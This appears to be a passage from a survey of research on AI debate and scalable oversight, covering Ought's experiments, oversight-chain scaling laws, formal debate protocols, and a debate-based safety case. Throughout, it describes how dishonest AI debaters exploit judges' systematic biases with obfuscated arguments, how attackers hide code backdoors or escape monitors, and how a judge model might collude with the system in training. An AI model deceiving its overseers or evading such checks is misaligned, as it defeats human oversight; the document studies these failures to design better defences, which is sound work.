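Irving later divided the problem into two questions, covering debate as well as amplification. Both methods are shortcuts for an enormous computation in which people would answer every question on every branch. The first question is whether that full computation would be safe, given the errors people would make in it. The second is whether training by debate produces a system that behaves like the full computation with some errors of that kind.

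If systematic bias leads the full tree of human judgements to the wrong answer, a training method that reproduces the tree perfectly will reach the wrong answer too. Irving is particularly concerned about plans to use scalable oversight on AI systems that do safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work. A tree of optimists would approve such a scheme even if no debater tried to mislead them. But he thinks a better-designed protocol might withstand some kinds of systematic error and so require less of the people in the tree.

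### Experiments on dividing questions among people

Most of the direct evidence on whether people can work in this way is old and comes from Ought, a non-profit that studied dividing reasoning into small, separate tasks. By the end of 2018, Ought (2018) had built one web application for answering questions by recursively splitting them and another, called Relay, that let participants divide the work as they liked. *Solving math problems by relay* describes a problem about prime numbers that was easy to divide. The solution needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, and someone could program that test in a ten-minute turn without understanding the rest of the solution.

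Larger questions went less smoothly. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album while reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a new judge, who faced the same choice between the two experts. Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. One tree grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and after more than two months the top question still had no answer. Ought responded with a version in which the experts agreed to explore a single branch, making the procedure similar to a debate.

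Ought (2020) then tested much smaller trees. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true. A claim counted as accepted only if every step in its tree passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 trees.

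When judges saw only the claim, their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, so they had no initial leaning. Once they saw evidence, their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even where the expert had written the claim to be false. The judges also disagreed widely. Averaging their estimates would have evened out their differences but kept the leaning towards "true".

Ought got its best result by relying almost entirely on the most sceptical judge at each step. The trees then accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%, compared with 55% for the claims alone. This rule corrects for credulity, but Ought chose it after seeing the answers. With the median judge and a stricter threshold, accuracy on the same trees was 55%. The experiment therefore shows that the right way to combine judgements depends on whether the judges are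 too credulous or too sceptical, but it gives little idea of how well a rule fixed in advance would have done.

The mistakes were often of a kind that more judges would not have fixed. Under a less sceptical rule, the trees accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics was the reason. The reviewer in fact cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, and so had no way to point out the missing evidence.

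Ought planned to use deeper trees and longer texts. Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, reported these results on a forum. Wei Dai later commented there that they did not seem very conclusive and that he could find nothing more recent.

### Oversight in a chain

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight would hold along a chain of models, each supervising a somewhat stronger successor. They had AI models play four games between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the supervision:

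- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy among them.
- In Debate, a judge decides between two debaters without seeing the source text.
- In Backdoor Code, a Guard inspects a program for a hidden malfunction.
- In Wargames, a simulated AI tries to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it.

Engels and colleagues gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role it played. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)), so a Houdini rated 400 points higher wins ten times out of eleven. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from a public ranking based on users' votes. In Debate, judges' ratings rose with general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed about the same. In Backdoor Code, attackers' ratings rose more with general ability than inspectors' did. Stronger attackers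 more often wrote backdoors that worked, but they did not hide them better.

A chain of supervisors succeeds only if every step does, so the probabilities multiply, as they do for the leaves of a tree. Suppose the strongest system is 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. If Guard and Houdini are evenly matched when they are equally able, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps of 200 points each both succeed 6% of the time (24% × 24%). If the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage, the chain succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two and 52% with four. Intermediate supervisors therefore help only when the game already favours the supervisor, and adding too many loses the benefit.

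With the number of steps chosen to give the best result, the estimated success rates at a 400-point gap were:

| Game | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debate judge does barely better than flipping a coin between the two debaters, which would be right half of the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so their much lower figures can't be compared directly with Debate's. Those figures fall further as the gap widens.

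Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from single games and did not run any chains. They prompted the models to deceive instead of training them to. They also assumed that the links succeed or fail independently, but noted that dependence between steps could compound errors or reduce them. They set aside the possibility that some positions are easier to argue for whether or not they are true, so the estimates do not cover a debate judge with a systematic bias.

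## What the mathematical proofs about debate assume about the judge

The informal case for honesty doesn't settle how much work a limited judge can oversee. Theorists can answer this exactly using complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, because they replace the judge with a mathematical object whose behaviour they fix in advance. Several theorems show that an honest debater can win under the right rules. How well these theorems apply to real debates depends on how closely that object resembles a real judge.

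### The judge as an oracle

The models divide the judge's work between a verifier, which applies the rules, and an oracle, O, which supplies human judgement. The verifier is a simple procedure that might, for instance, read one line of the debate and declare a winner. It must be fast, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. The oracle takes any question short enough to put to a person and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no in a single step. The verifier and the debaters can query the oracle but have no access to how it reaches its answers.

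Theorists write M^O for a computation M that consults the oracle. M need not be a computer program. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, M is a researcher's plan for reviewing the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan tells an AI system to search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest statistically. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so each study requires a question to the oracle. Putting all these questions to people would be slow and expensive, so debate aims to get the same result by asking people only a few of them.

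The debaters may consult the oracle too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret a verifier's query as asking a real person, and a debater's query as the debater's own prediction of what a person would say, based on what it learned about people in training. This prediction takes no human time, and the debater may lie about the result.

The oracle is also the reason for having two debaters. For problems with a complete mathematical definition, a single untrusted AI system can convince a fast verifier of anything that a debate could establish. This is not generally true when the computation consults an oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that if the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the verifier would have to check them all. A second debater makes this unnecessary by pointing to the wrong answer.

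### A judge who sees one position in eight

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate lets a fast judge decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game of limited length when both players play perfectly. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power and so always find the best move.

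For example, in a three-move game, Alice moves left or right, then Bob does, then Alice does again. The game ends in one of eight positions, and the judge can tell whether any given position is a win or a loss for Alice.

| Alice opens | Bob replies | Alice ends with left | Alice ends with right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | loss | win |
| Left | Right | win | loss |
| Right | Left | loss | loss |
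| Right | Right | win | win |

To decide whether Alice can force a win, a judge working alone would have to go through the table. In a debate, one debater claims that she can and plays her moves, while the other denies it and plays Bob's. Alice opens with left. If Bob replies left, she plays right and wins, and if he replies right, she plays left and wins. The judge looks at the one final position they reach and rules for Alice. If the claim were false, Bob would have a winning reply to either opening, and the judge would see a position in which Alice had lost. Even in a game of 40 moves, which has about 1.1 trillion final positions, the judge looks at only one.

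To cover other problems in PSPACE, the debaters turn a computation into a game of this kind. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. Bob says which half contains an error, and Alice then states the midpoint of that half. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so after about 30 rounds a computation of a billion steps is reduced to a single step, which the judge checks.

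### What counts as the right answer

The final positions in the game are wins or losses whatever the judge thinks, but the models contain no such independent fact when people supply the judgements. Theorists define the right answer to a question x as M^O(x), the result that the computation M would return if it consulted the oracle O, which represents human judgement, every time it needed to. The oracle's answer to a leaf question is therefore correct by definition. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* likewise counts supervision as effective if it gives an AI system the same incentives in training as unlimited human judgement would.

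Suppose the judge of the three-move game systematically mistakes the position after left, left, right for a loss for Alice, but judges the other seven correctly. If Alice opens with left, Bob answers left, and both of her last moves lead to positions that the judge calls losses. Opening with right doesn't help her, because Bob replies left and wins on correct verdicts. The debate therefore ends with the answer that Alice cannot force a win. The same judge would have reached that answer by examining all eight positions, so the debate meets the theorem's standard. The theorem guarantees the answer that follows from the judge's verdicts, even when those verdicts are biased.

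This judge judges seven of the eight positions correctly, but Bob can steer the debate to the eighth. In a longer game, one misjudged position among a trillion could have the same effect.

Irving later separated the question of whether a debate reproduces the full tree of human judgements from the question of whether that tree gives good answers. The theorems address the first question and assume that the tree gives good answers.

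### Doubly-efficient debate

Under the 2018 theorem, an honest debater might have to search every possibility to win, which no real system can do. The protocols that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023 remove this requirement. The honest debater does little more work than the task itself takes and can still beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. The debate is doubly efficient because the honest debater and the verifier both need only limited effort.

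In the simplest version, Alice writes out the whole computation, including her prediction of every answer that people would give. Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The verifier reads that step and asks a person at most one question. If the caffeine review involves 2,000 studies, Alice predicts 2,000 verdicts and a person checks at most one. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, but the number of human judgements does not grow.

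This version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Real raters disagree, so the main theorem uses an oracle that answers yes with some probability, with a new random draw each time. For each question, Alice states the probability p that a person would say yes. She and Bob then each choose a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part, and count the answer as yes if the result is no greater than p. As long as one of them picks at random, the other cannot bias the result.

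Bob can stop the debate at any step and object. The verifier then polls people and compares the share who say yes with p, Alice's prediction. In the caffeine review, Alice might predict that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If the share in the poll is close enough to three-quarters, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

The poll can miss small errors in p, and these could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz. This means that if any other oracle O′ has a chance of answering yes that differs from O's by at most δ on every question, replacing O with O′ changes the chance that the whole computation returns yes by less than K × δ.

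Suppose a plan asks people 100 questions and returns yes only if all 100 answers are yes. If people are certain to say yes to each question, the plan always returns yes. If the chance of a yes drops to 99% per question, the plan returns yes only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A shift of one percentage point moves the result by 63 points, so K must be at least 63. A plan that followed the majority of the 100 answers would still return yes almost every time.

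The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises this probability. The number of human judgements depends on K and not on the length of the task, but it can be enormous. For K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require a poll of about 20 million answers, enough to detect an error of 1/600 in p. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The theorem describes how the number of judgements grows and does not estimate how many a real debate would need.

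The Lipschitz condition also gives some protection against a biased judge. Suppose K is 2 and real people differ from ideal judges by at most five percentage points on every question. The final result then shifts by less than ten points, so a plan that would be right at least two-thirds of the time with ideal judges is still right more than half the time.

That protection disappears if most people are wrong about some question. The gap between real and ideal judges might then be 70 points, and the condition allows any result. If raters distrust every study that a coffee company paid for, the debater who accurately predicts that distrust counts as the honest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work with an oracle that answers some questions wrongly. They also acknowledged that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can predict human judgements.

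### When neither debater can find the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, which may make it far too long. Suppose an AI system reaches an answer in 1,000 steps by methods that people can't follow, and each step takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a shortcut in two rounds. Alice lists her 1,000 steps and Bob picks one. She explains only that step, and he picks one step of the explanation for the judge to check. Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million, and further rounds would reduce the number more.

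The shortcut works only if Bob can tell which step is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example it credits to Barnes. Alice falsely claims that x, a number of about 600 digits, is prime. In fact, x is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows x is not prime without revealing its factors.

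Alice divides the numbers up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor of x. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor x, and widely used encryption depends on how difficult that is. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picks into ten again, and so on for about 300 rounds. His chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. When one number remains, the judge tries to divide x by it, finds that it doesn't divide evenly, and rules for Alice.

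A judge who has no bias and makes no mistakes still never sees the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose without prompting in earlier experiments, so they may be a natural result of rewarding debaters for winning.

### Prover-estimator debate

The remedy of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which they first circulated in 2025, relieves Bob of having to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

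1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She splits the question into a few subclaims, with a fixed rule for combining their answers.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
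5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with Bob's probability for it.
6. At a leaf question, the human-judgement oracle takes the place of the random draw.

In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob gives a probability of zero that x is prime. He says that one of the ten ranges contains a factor and treats all ten as equally likely to contain it, so each claim of "no factor here" has a 90% chance of being true. Alice now has to pick a range and bet on whether Bob's 90% is too high or too low. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the range has no factor and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so her average gain is zero. She could profit only if she knew more than Bob about where the factor is, and she doesn't, so her obfuscated argument no longer wins.

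Bob could try to cheat by giving false probabilities to an honest Alice. To prevent this, the stakes rise from round to round by a factor ρ (rho). With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, Alice's opening answer is worth 1/256 to her if it matches a random draw from Bob's first probability. The next three bets have stakes of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the last bet, which the oracle settles, has a stake of 1. If Bob gives a probability of zero for a true claim, he saves the 1/256, but he must eventually either contradict himself or disagree with the oracle. Even if he changes his probabilities between rounds as cleverly as possible, he loses 1/64 on average.

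That last figure depends on a stability condition. Without it, Bob could spread a large lie over many subclaims, each only slightly wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if making each subclaim's answer wrong with probability at most ε changes the combined answer with probability at most ρ × ε.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one wrong paper is enough and ρ is 50. An argument that needs all ten of its steps to hold has ρ = 10. The 2025 version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three authors who joined later found and corrected the error.

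If the arguments are stable and Alice can answer their subclaims correctly, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by being honest, where d is the number of levels. If she lies on some share of the questions, Bob can reduce her earnings by about the same share. At equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε is a small number set by the theorem's conditions. An honest estimator can counter a dishonest prover even if her argument is unstable, but the protocol also rejects correct arguments that are unstable, such as long mathematical proofs.

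Bob also needs more computing power as the number of subclaims q rises, because he has to consider every combination of answers. The bound on his computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. For 99 papers in a single split, the factor is 2^297, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

In this protocol, people judge only the leaf question, which carries the highest stakes. In the example with ρ = 4, the earlier stakes add up to about a third of the final one. The high final stake makes Bob answerable to human judgement, but it also lets an error by the judge outweigh everything the debaters got right earlier.

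### A protocol for sensitive arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob then checks whether the argument is too sensitive, meaning that a few wrong subclaims could overturn it. If it is, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the last subclaim, Alice wins if her answer matches the oracle's.

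The measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, equals ρ. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her and she is lying about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim if he checks one at random. If she says that 50 papers support her, his chance could be as low as 1 in 50. He can object to an argument with such a narrow majority without reading any of the papers.

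A debate over d levels catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so 293 debates have at least a 99% chance of catching the false claim. Each debate ends in one human judgement, so this takes 293 judgements. If every level splits a claim into 99 subclaims, checking the whole tree would take 970,299 judgements.

Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate in several ways. Their guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas the earlier one holds on average over many questions. Under their rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Under the earlier rules, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so developers would have to keep retraining him as she changes. The new rules also don't require Bob to estimate probabilities for the subclaims, as long as he understands how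 they fit together.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask the oracle questions and see its answers. With ρ = 4 and three levels, any such protocol that is right 99% of the time needs at least 63 human judgements. To do better, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how human judgement works internally, much as a programmer can read a program's code. Li and colleagues doubt that the existing mathematical techniques for this could apply to people.

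The protocol still requires a stable argument, and Alice has to be able to answer every subclaim. It also relies on people to judge whether the rule for combining subclaims is valid, for instance whether a majority of papers should settle the matter. In Ought's trees of film-review claims, judges often failed to notice at this step that a key piece of evidence was missing.

The oracle in this model never varies, and the protocol tolerates little variation in a real judge. If the judge erred at random on 1% of leaf questions, and Alice lost if any of the 293 debates went against her, an honest Alice would lose about 95% of the time. Having three people answer each leaf question and taking the majority answer would reduce that to about 8%. Where people share an error, a dishonest Alice wins by giving the answer they expect.

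Chen and colleagues use a similar condition to do without the second debater. They call a computation robust if its result stays the same when up to a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then check a random sample of the answers, and the number of checks grows with 1/ε. For example, with 66 supporting papers out of 99, the majority survives up to 16 changed answers, or about 16% of the total. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that a few changed answers could overturn would mean little.

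Robustness connects the oracle's answers to the truth. If the judge is wrong about no more than 16 of the 99 papers, M^O returns the same majority that a perfect judge would. The condition limits the number of errors, whatever their cause, so it allows a systematic error that affects few papers. A prejudice against a whole research method could easily affect more than 16. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, but neither would remove a prejudice that people share.

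### How little the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so the amount they must read also matters. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits (zeros and ones) that a verifier must inspect to decide a debate correctly. They prove that, for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, this number need only grow with the logarithm of the input's length, reaching around 20 for an input of a million bits.

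The proof treats a computation as a network of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. In a network of a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate, one gives its value and two give its inputs. The judge then checks whether the value follows from the inputs. The debaters have unlimited computing power in this model, and they may have to write a great deal that the judge never reads.

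The verdict depends heavily on the judge reading these few bits correctly. A judge with a 1% chance of misreading each bit will misread at least one of the 23 in about 21% of debates. A majority vote of three readers on each bit lowers this to about 0.7%.

A systematic error does more harm, because a debater chooses what the judge reads. If a judge checks every gate in the network correctly except one that they always misjudge, Bob can win by naming that gate whenever Alice has told the truth. Alice can prevent this only by writing down the wrong value that the judge expects, which then introduces the error into every later step that uses that value. A judge who is right 99.9999% of the time on random gates could therefore decide every such debate wrongly.

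The theorem excludes this case because it assumes a verifier that never errs and a problem with fixed mathematical rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question how many judgements a debate would need if the verifier also had to consult people about their values.

| Theorem | What it guarantees | What it assumes about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, 2018 | A fast judge can decide any PSPACE problem if the debaters have unlimited computing power | Judges the final step correctly; with an oracle, its answer counts as correct |
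| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed answers | The honest debater wins with little more work than the task takes, and a person answers at most one question | Always gives the same answer to a question, and that answer counts as correct |
| Doubly-efficient debate, varying answers | The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and the number of human judgements depends on K, not on the length of the task | Varies at random around a fixed probability, and that probability counts as correct |
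| Prover-estimator debate | At equilibrium, Alice is right on more than 1 − 5ε of questions, if she can find stable arguments that she can answer | Gives fixed answers to leaf questions, which count as correct and carry the highest stakes |
| Sensitive debate | Each debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d | Gives fixed answers to leaf questions, which count as correct, and recognises valid rules for combining subclaims |
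| Single AI system, robust computation | A verifier can confirm the result by checking a sample of the oracle's answers | Gives fixed answers; the result matches a perfect judge's if no more than a fraction ε of them are wrong |
| Few bits to inspect | The judge reads a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length | Reads every bit correctly and applies fixed rules without error |

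## Debate rules for a judge who is sometimes systematically wrong

The theorems about debate count the judge's answers as correct by definition, but a developer who wants to deploy a system needs answers that are true. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at UK AISI worked out what else the developer would have to establish. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

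Their example is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, does one or two weeks of human work and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They train the agent by debate beforehand and continue the same training while it is in use. The safety case makes four claims:

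1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies. This requires evidence that they are not avoiding moves that would earn high rewards, and nobody yet knows how to get it.
2. Debaters who play that well answer wrongly in at most a small fraction of cases. This requires stable arguments, a protocol in which obfuscated arguments do not win, and good human input.
3. The error rate stays that low during use. This requires continued training on the same rewards.
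4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome. This requires a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad actions do little harm.

### The judge's part in the safety case

Good human input means that the judge rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions that come up. In practice, an AI model that imitates human judges would decide most debates, so both the human judges' systematic errors and any that the model adds when imitating them must be limited. UK AISI sets random errors aside because they should average out during training.

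Trial debates could provide evidence of how well people judge. In mathematics, developers can compare verdicts with known answers, but someone who judges mathematics well may still judge other subjects badly. Where nobody knows the answers, developers can only check that verdicts look reasonable and show no familiar bias, so they would miss unfamiliar biases. They also have to decide how much systematic error is acceptable. The main worry about the model that imitates human judges is that it might deliberately misrepresent their judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. This model doesn't need to be more capable than a person, so tests might show that it is incapable of such a scheme. UK AISI leaves open whether that argument would work for capable judge models.

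Accurate answers at the leaves may not be enough, because a judge who sees only one leaf would not notice that a word changed meaning between subclaims. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate does not.

If the judge is biased, meeting the other conditions can make matters worse. Debaters who explore thoroughly are more likely to find the bias, and continued training keeps rewarding them for using it. In the sketch, developers use a finished paper only if it passes every one of several debates, but this doesn't help much against a fixed bias. A false paper with an independent 10% chance of passing each debate would pass five in a row about once in 100,000 times, while one that exploits the bias would pass all five.

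Systematic errors also undermine the claim about low stakes. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotaging a paper takes ten bad actions. If the bad actions are independent, about one run in nine million contains ten or more. But if the judge has a blind spot in one subject, and one run in 100 concerns that subject, all the bad actions could fall in those runs. The average rate would still be 0.1%, but each of those runs would contain 100 bad actions.

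UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. One of its suggestions is to let debaters block questions they think people are biased about.

### Letting the critic overwrite the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) turned this suggestion into a rule. He assumes that the judge has at most an ε (epsilon) chance of being wrong on a question drawn at random from a probability distribution μ (mu), and that nobody knows which questions the judge gets wrong.

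Developers would deal separately with the judge's errors when they know where it makes them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, the experimenters foresaw that a debater might cite mathematical results that do not exist, so they told the AI judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it. This stops debaters from winning with invented results, but the judge also rejects some correct solutions.

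To handle judge errors in unknown places, Irving lets the critic override some of the judge's answers. Alice defends a claim, and Bob, the critic, tries to refute it. Bob chooses a set of questions, and whenever the judge answers one of them during the debate, he can replace that answer with any answer he likes, without giving a reason. The only restriction is that a question drawn from the distribution μ must have probability at most ε of being in his set.

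This limit makes Bob's set just large enough to hold every question the judge gets wrong. If Alice's claim is false and Bob knows where the errors are, he can correct all of them, so the judge makes no mistakes and Alice loses. But the rule also allows a dishonest Bob to overwrite correct answers that support a true claim. Alice can therefore win only if her claim has an argument that survives every set Bob is allowed to choose. Irving states this result for debaters with unlimited computing power.

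Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may void 100 answers. If a claim depends on the answers to all three of its leaf questions, he can defeat it by voiding one. If any one of the three answers would be enough to support the claim, he can void all three and have 97 left. In both cases, the claim loses even if it is true and the judge answered every question correctly.

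Now suppose that 300 separate studies each prove a claim on their own, and that each study has its own leaf question. Bob can void 100 of the answers, and in the worst case the judge's errors remove another 100. That leaves 100 studies, any of which is enough to prove the claim. A claim is certain to survive if at least 201 separate pieces of evidence each prove it on their own.

A claim that needs a majority of the 300 studies is harder to establish. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, at least 251 studies must support it, so that 151 remain after Bob has overwritten 100 answers. If the judge also gets 100 answers wrong, unanimous support is not enough.

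The supports must also be independent. If all 300 studies used the same dataset and the argument asks whether that dataset is sound, Bob only has to void that one answer. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* describes a similar weakness in prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make an argument stable by taking a majority over pieces of evidence they assume are independent, and they acknowledge that they cannot verify independence by asking the human-judgement oracle.

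Irving's rule rejects many true claims to keep out false ones. His alternative is to design the full computation to avoid the judge's blind spots by asking different questions, but he thought this was a lot to demand. He was also less sure how the overwriting rule would work for real debaters, who can use only sets of questions they can describe efficiently. Bob could describe a distrust of industry-funded studies in one sentence, but he would have much more trouble describing 100 unrelated mistakes.

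### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

A judge's error rate depends on which questions developers measure it on. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the leaf questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. Debaters might concentrate on strange questions that are very rare in the natural distribution.

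Suppose the judge gets 50 of the 10,000 ordinary questions wrong, an error rate of 0.5%. A dishonest debater gains by steering the debate to one of those 50, so training might eventually lead debaters to do this in 80% of debates. The judge would then be wrong in about 80% of debates, even though testing it on ordinary questions would still show an error rate of 0.5%.

The choice of distribution also determines how much Bob can void. If his 1% limit applies to ordinary questions, he can void all 50 that the judge gets wrong, and false claims that depend on them lose. But he can also void many rare questions. If each technical question about AI research makes up one in a million ordinary questions, he can void 10,000 of them, perhaps including everything Alice needs. If the limit applies to the questions that come up in debates, he can void only 1% of those. When the judge gets 80% of them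 wrong, most of the errors remain and false claims can win.

Developers can observe the induced questions by recording what trained debaters ask, whereas they may not know the natural distribution. But the induced questions change as the debaters learn, so an error rate measured halfway through training may be out of date by the end. Irving says the limit on the judge's errors is still an assumption for either distribution.

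### A frozen copy of the critic

Bob also needs a way to specify which answers he will void. He can't list them, because even if every question were only 100 bits long, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible questions. Irving's solution uses a saved copy of a debater, as cross-examination does.

After the debate question is set, the developers save a copy of Bob, whom Irving calls Cliff. They ask Cliff whether a leaf question is in Bob's set, and return him to his saved state before each query so he can't adapt his answers to earlier ones. Alice and Bob then debate, and Bob answers any question that Cliff rejects. Both can predict what Cliff will reject, so Alice can look for an argument that avoids those questions.

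The developers test Cliff beforehand on a sample of questions drawn from μ to check that he does not reject too many. In a sample of 10,000, a Cliff who rejects 1% of questions would usually reject between 80 and 120, while one who rejects 2% would reject about 200. Only Cliff has to respond, so no human has to spend time answering the questions.

Cliff has to know what to reject before anyone has made an argument, so he would need to have worked out where the judge goes wrong on every question the debate might reach. Irving considered building up Cliff's decisions as the debate moves down the tree, with each branch getting a share of the permitted rejections. But different branches can lead to the same question, such as whether test questions had leaked into a model's training data. If Bob voids that answer, he affects every branch that depends on it, so the developers cannot treat the branches'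 shares as separate. Irving did not know how to solve this.

### Wei Dai's objections

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could decide what ε should be. Irving wanted an assumption that experiments could verify, but for many questions that people would judge in a debate, there are no correct answers to compare theirs with.

Irving gave two answers. Developers can sometimes get more accurate judgements by spending more, for example on teams with more expertise and time, and then compare ordinary judgements with these. The comparison requires knowing μ, which he conceded is hard. Or they can raise ε until the system stops making progress on its work, then lower it a little. Irving didn't think the second option was very good, but he expected developers to have to set a number of safety limits this way.

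Comparing judges with a better team can establish a minimum for their error rate, but not a maximum. Suppose ordinary judges disagree with the team on 60 of the 10,000 questions, and the team is right each time. This suggests an error rate of 0.6%, which is below 1%. But if the judges and the team make the same mistakes on another 70 questions, the true rate is 1.3%, and Bob can no longer correct every error. The other option finds the largest ε at which the system can still do useful work, but it doesn't measure the judge's error rate, which may be higher than that. Dai's objection therefore still stands for biases that the better team shares.

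Dai also suspected that Bob could void every relevant answer. He imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that correctly reports whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice says that one program stops but cannot prove it herself. The answers that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob can void them all. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and he asked whether Bob chooses the set of answers to void after seeing the question under debate.

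Irving's reply did not address this objection, but in his procedure the developers copy Bob after the debate has its question, as Dai assumed. With 10,000 questions and 100 voids, Bob can block every answer on any subject with 100 questions or fewer. Alice can then establish a claim about that subject only with evidence from elsewhere. If Bob had to choose his voids before seeing the question, he could not target one subject, but Cliff would need to know the judge's errors in every subject. The objection stands as a criticism of the rule's usefulness, but it does not show that false claims would win, because voiding too many answers only makes it harder for Alice to prove anything.

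Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that explaining human error requires a much more complex theory. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. Irving's assumption is about how many questions the judge gets wrong. If a judge answers a question correctly when asked plainly but wrongly after a debater flatters them, a test with plain questions would miss the error.

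### One exploitable kind of error

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that solutions are urgently needed.

 

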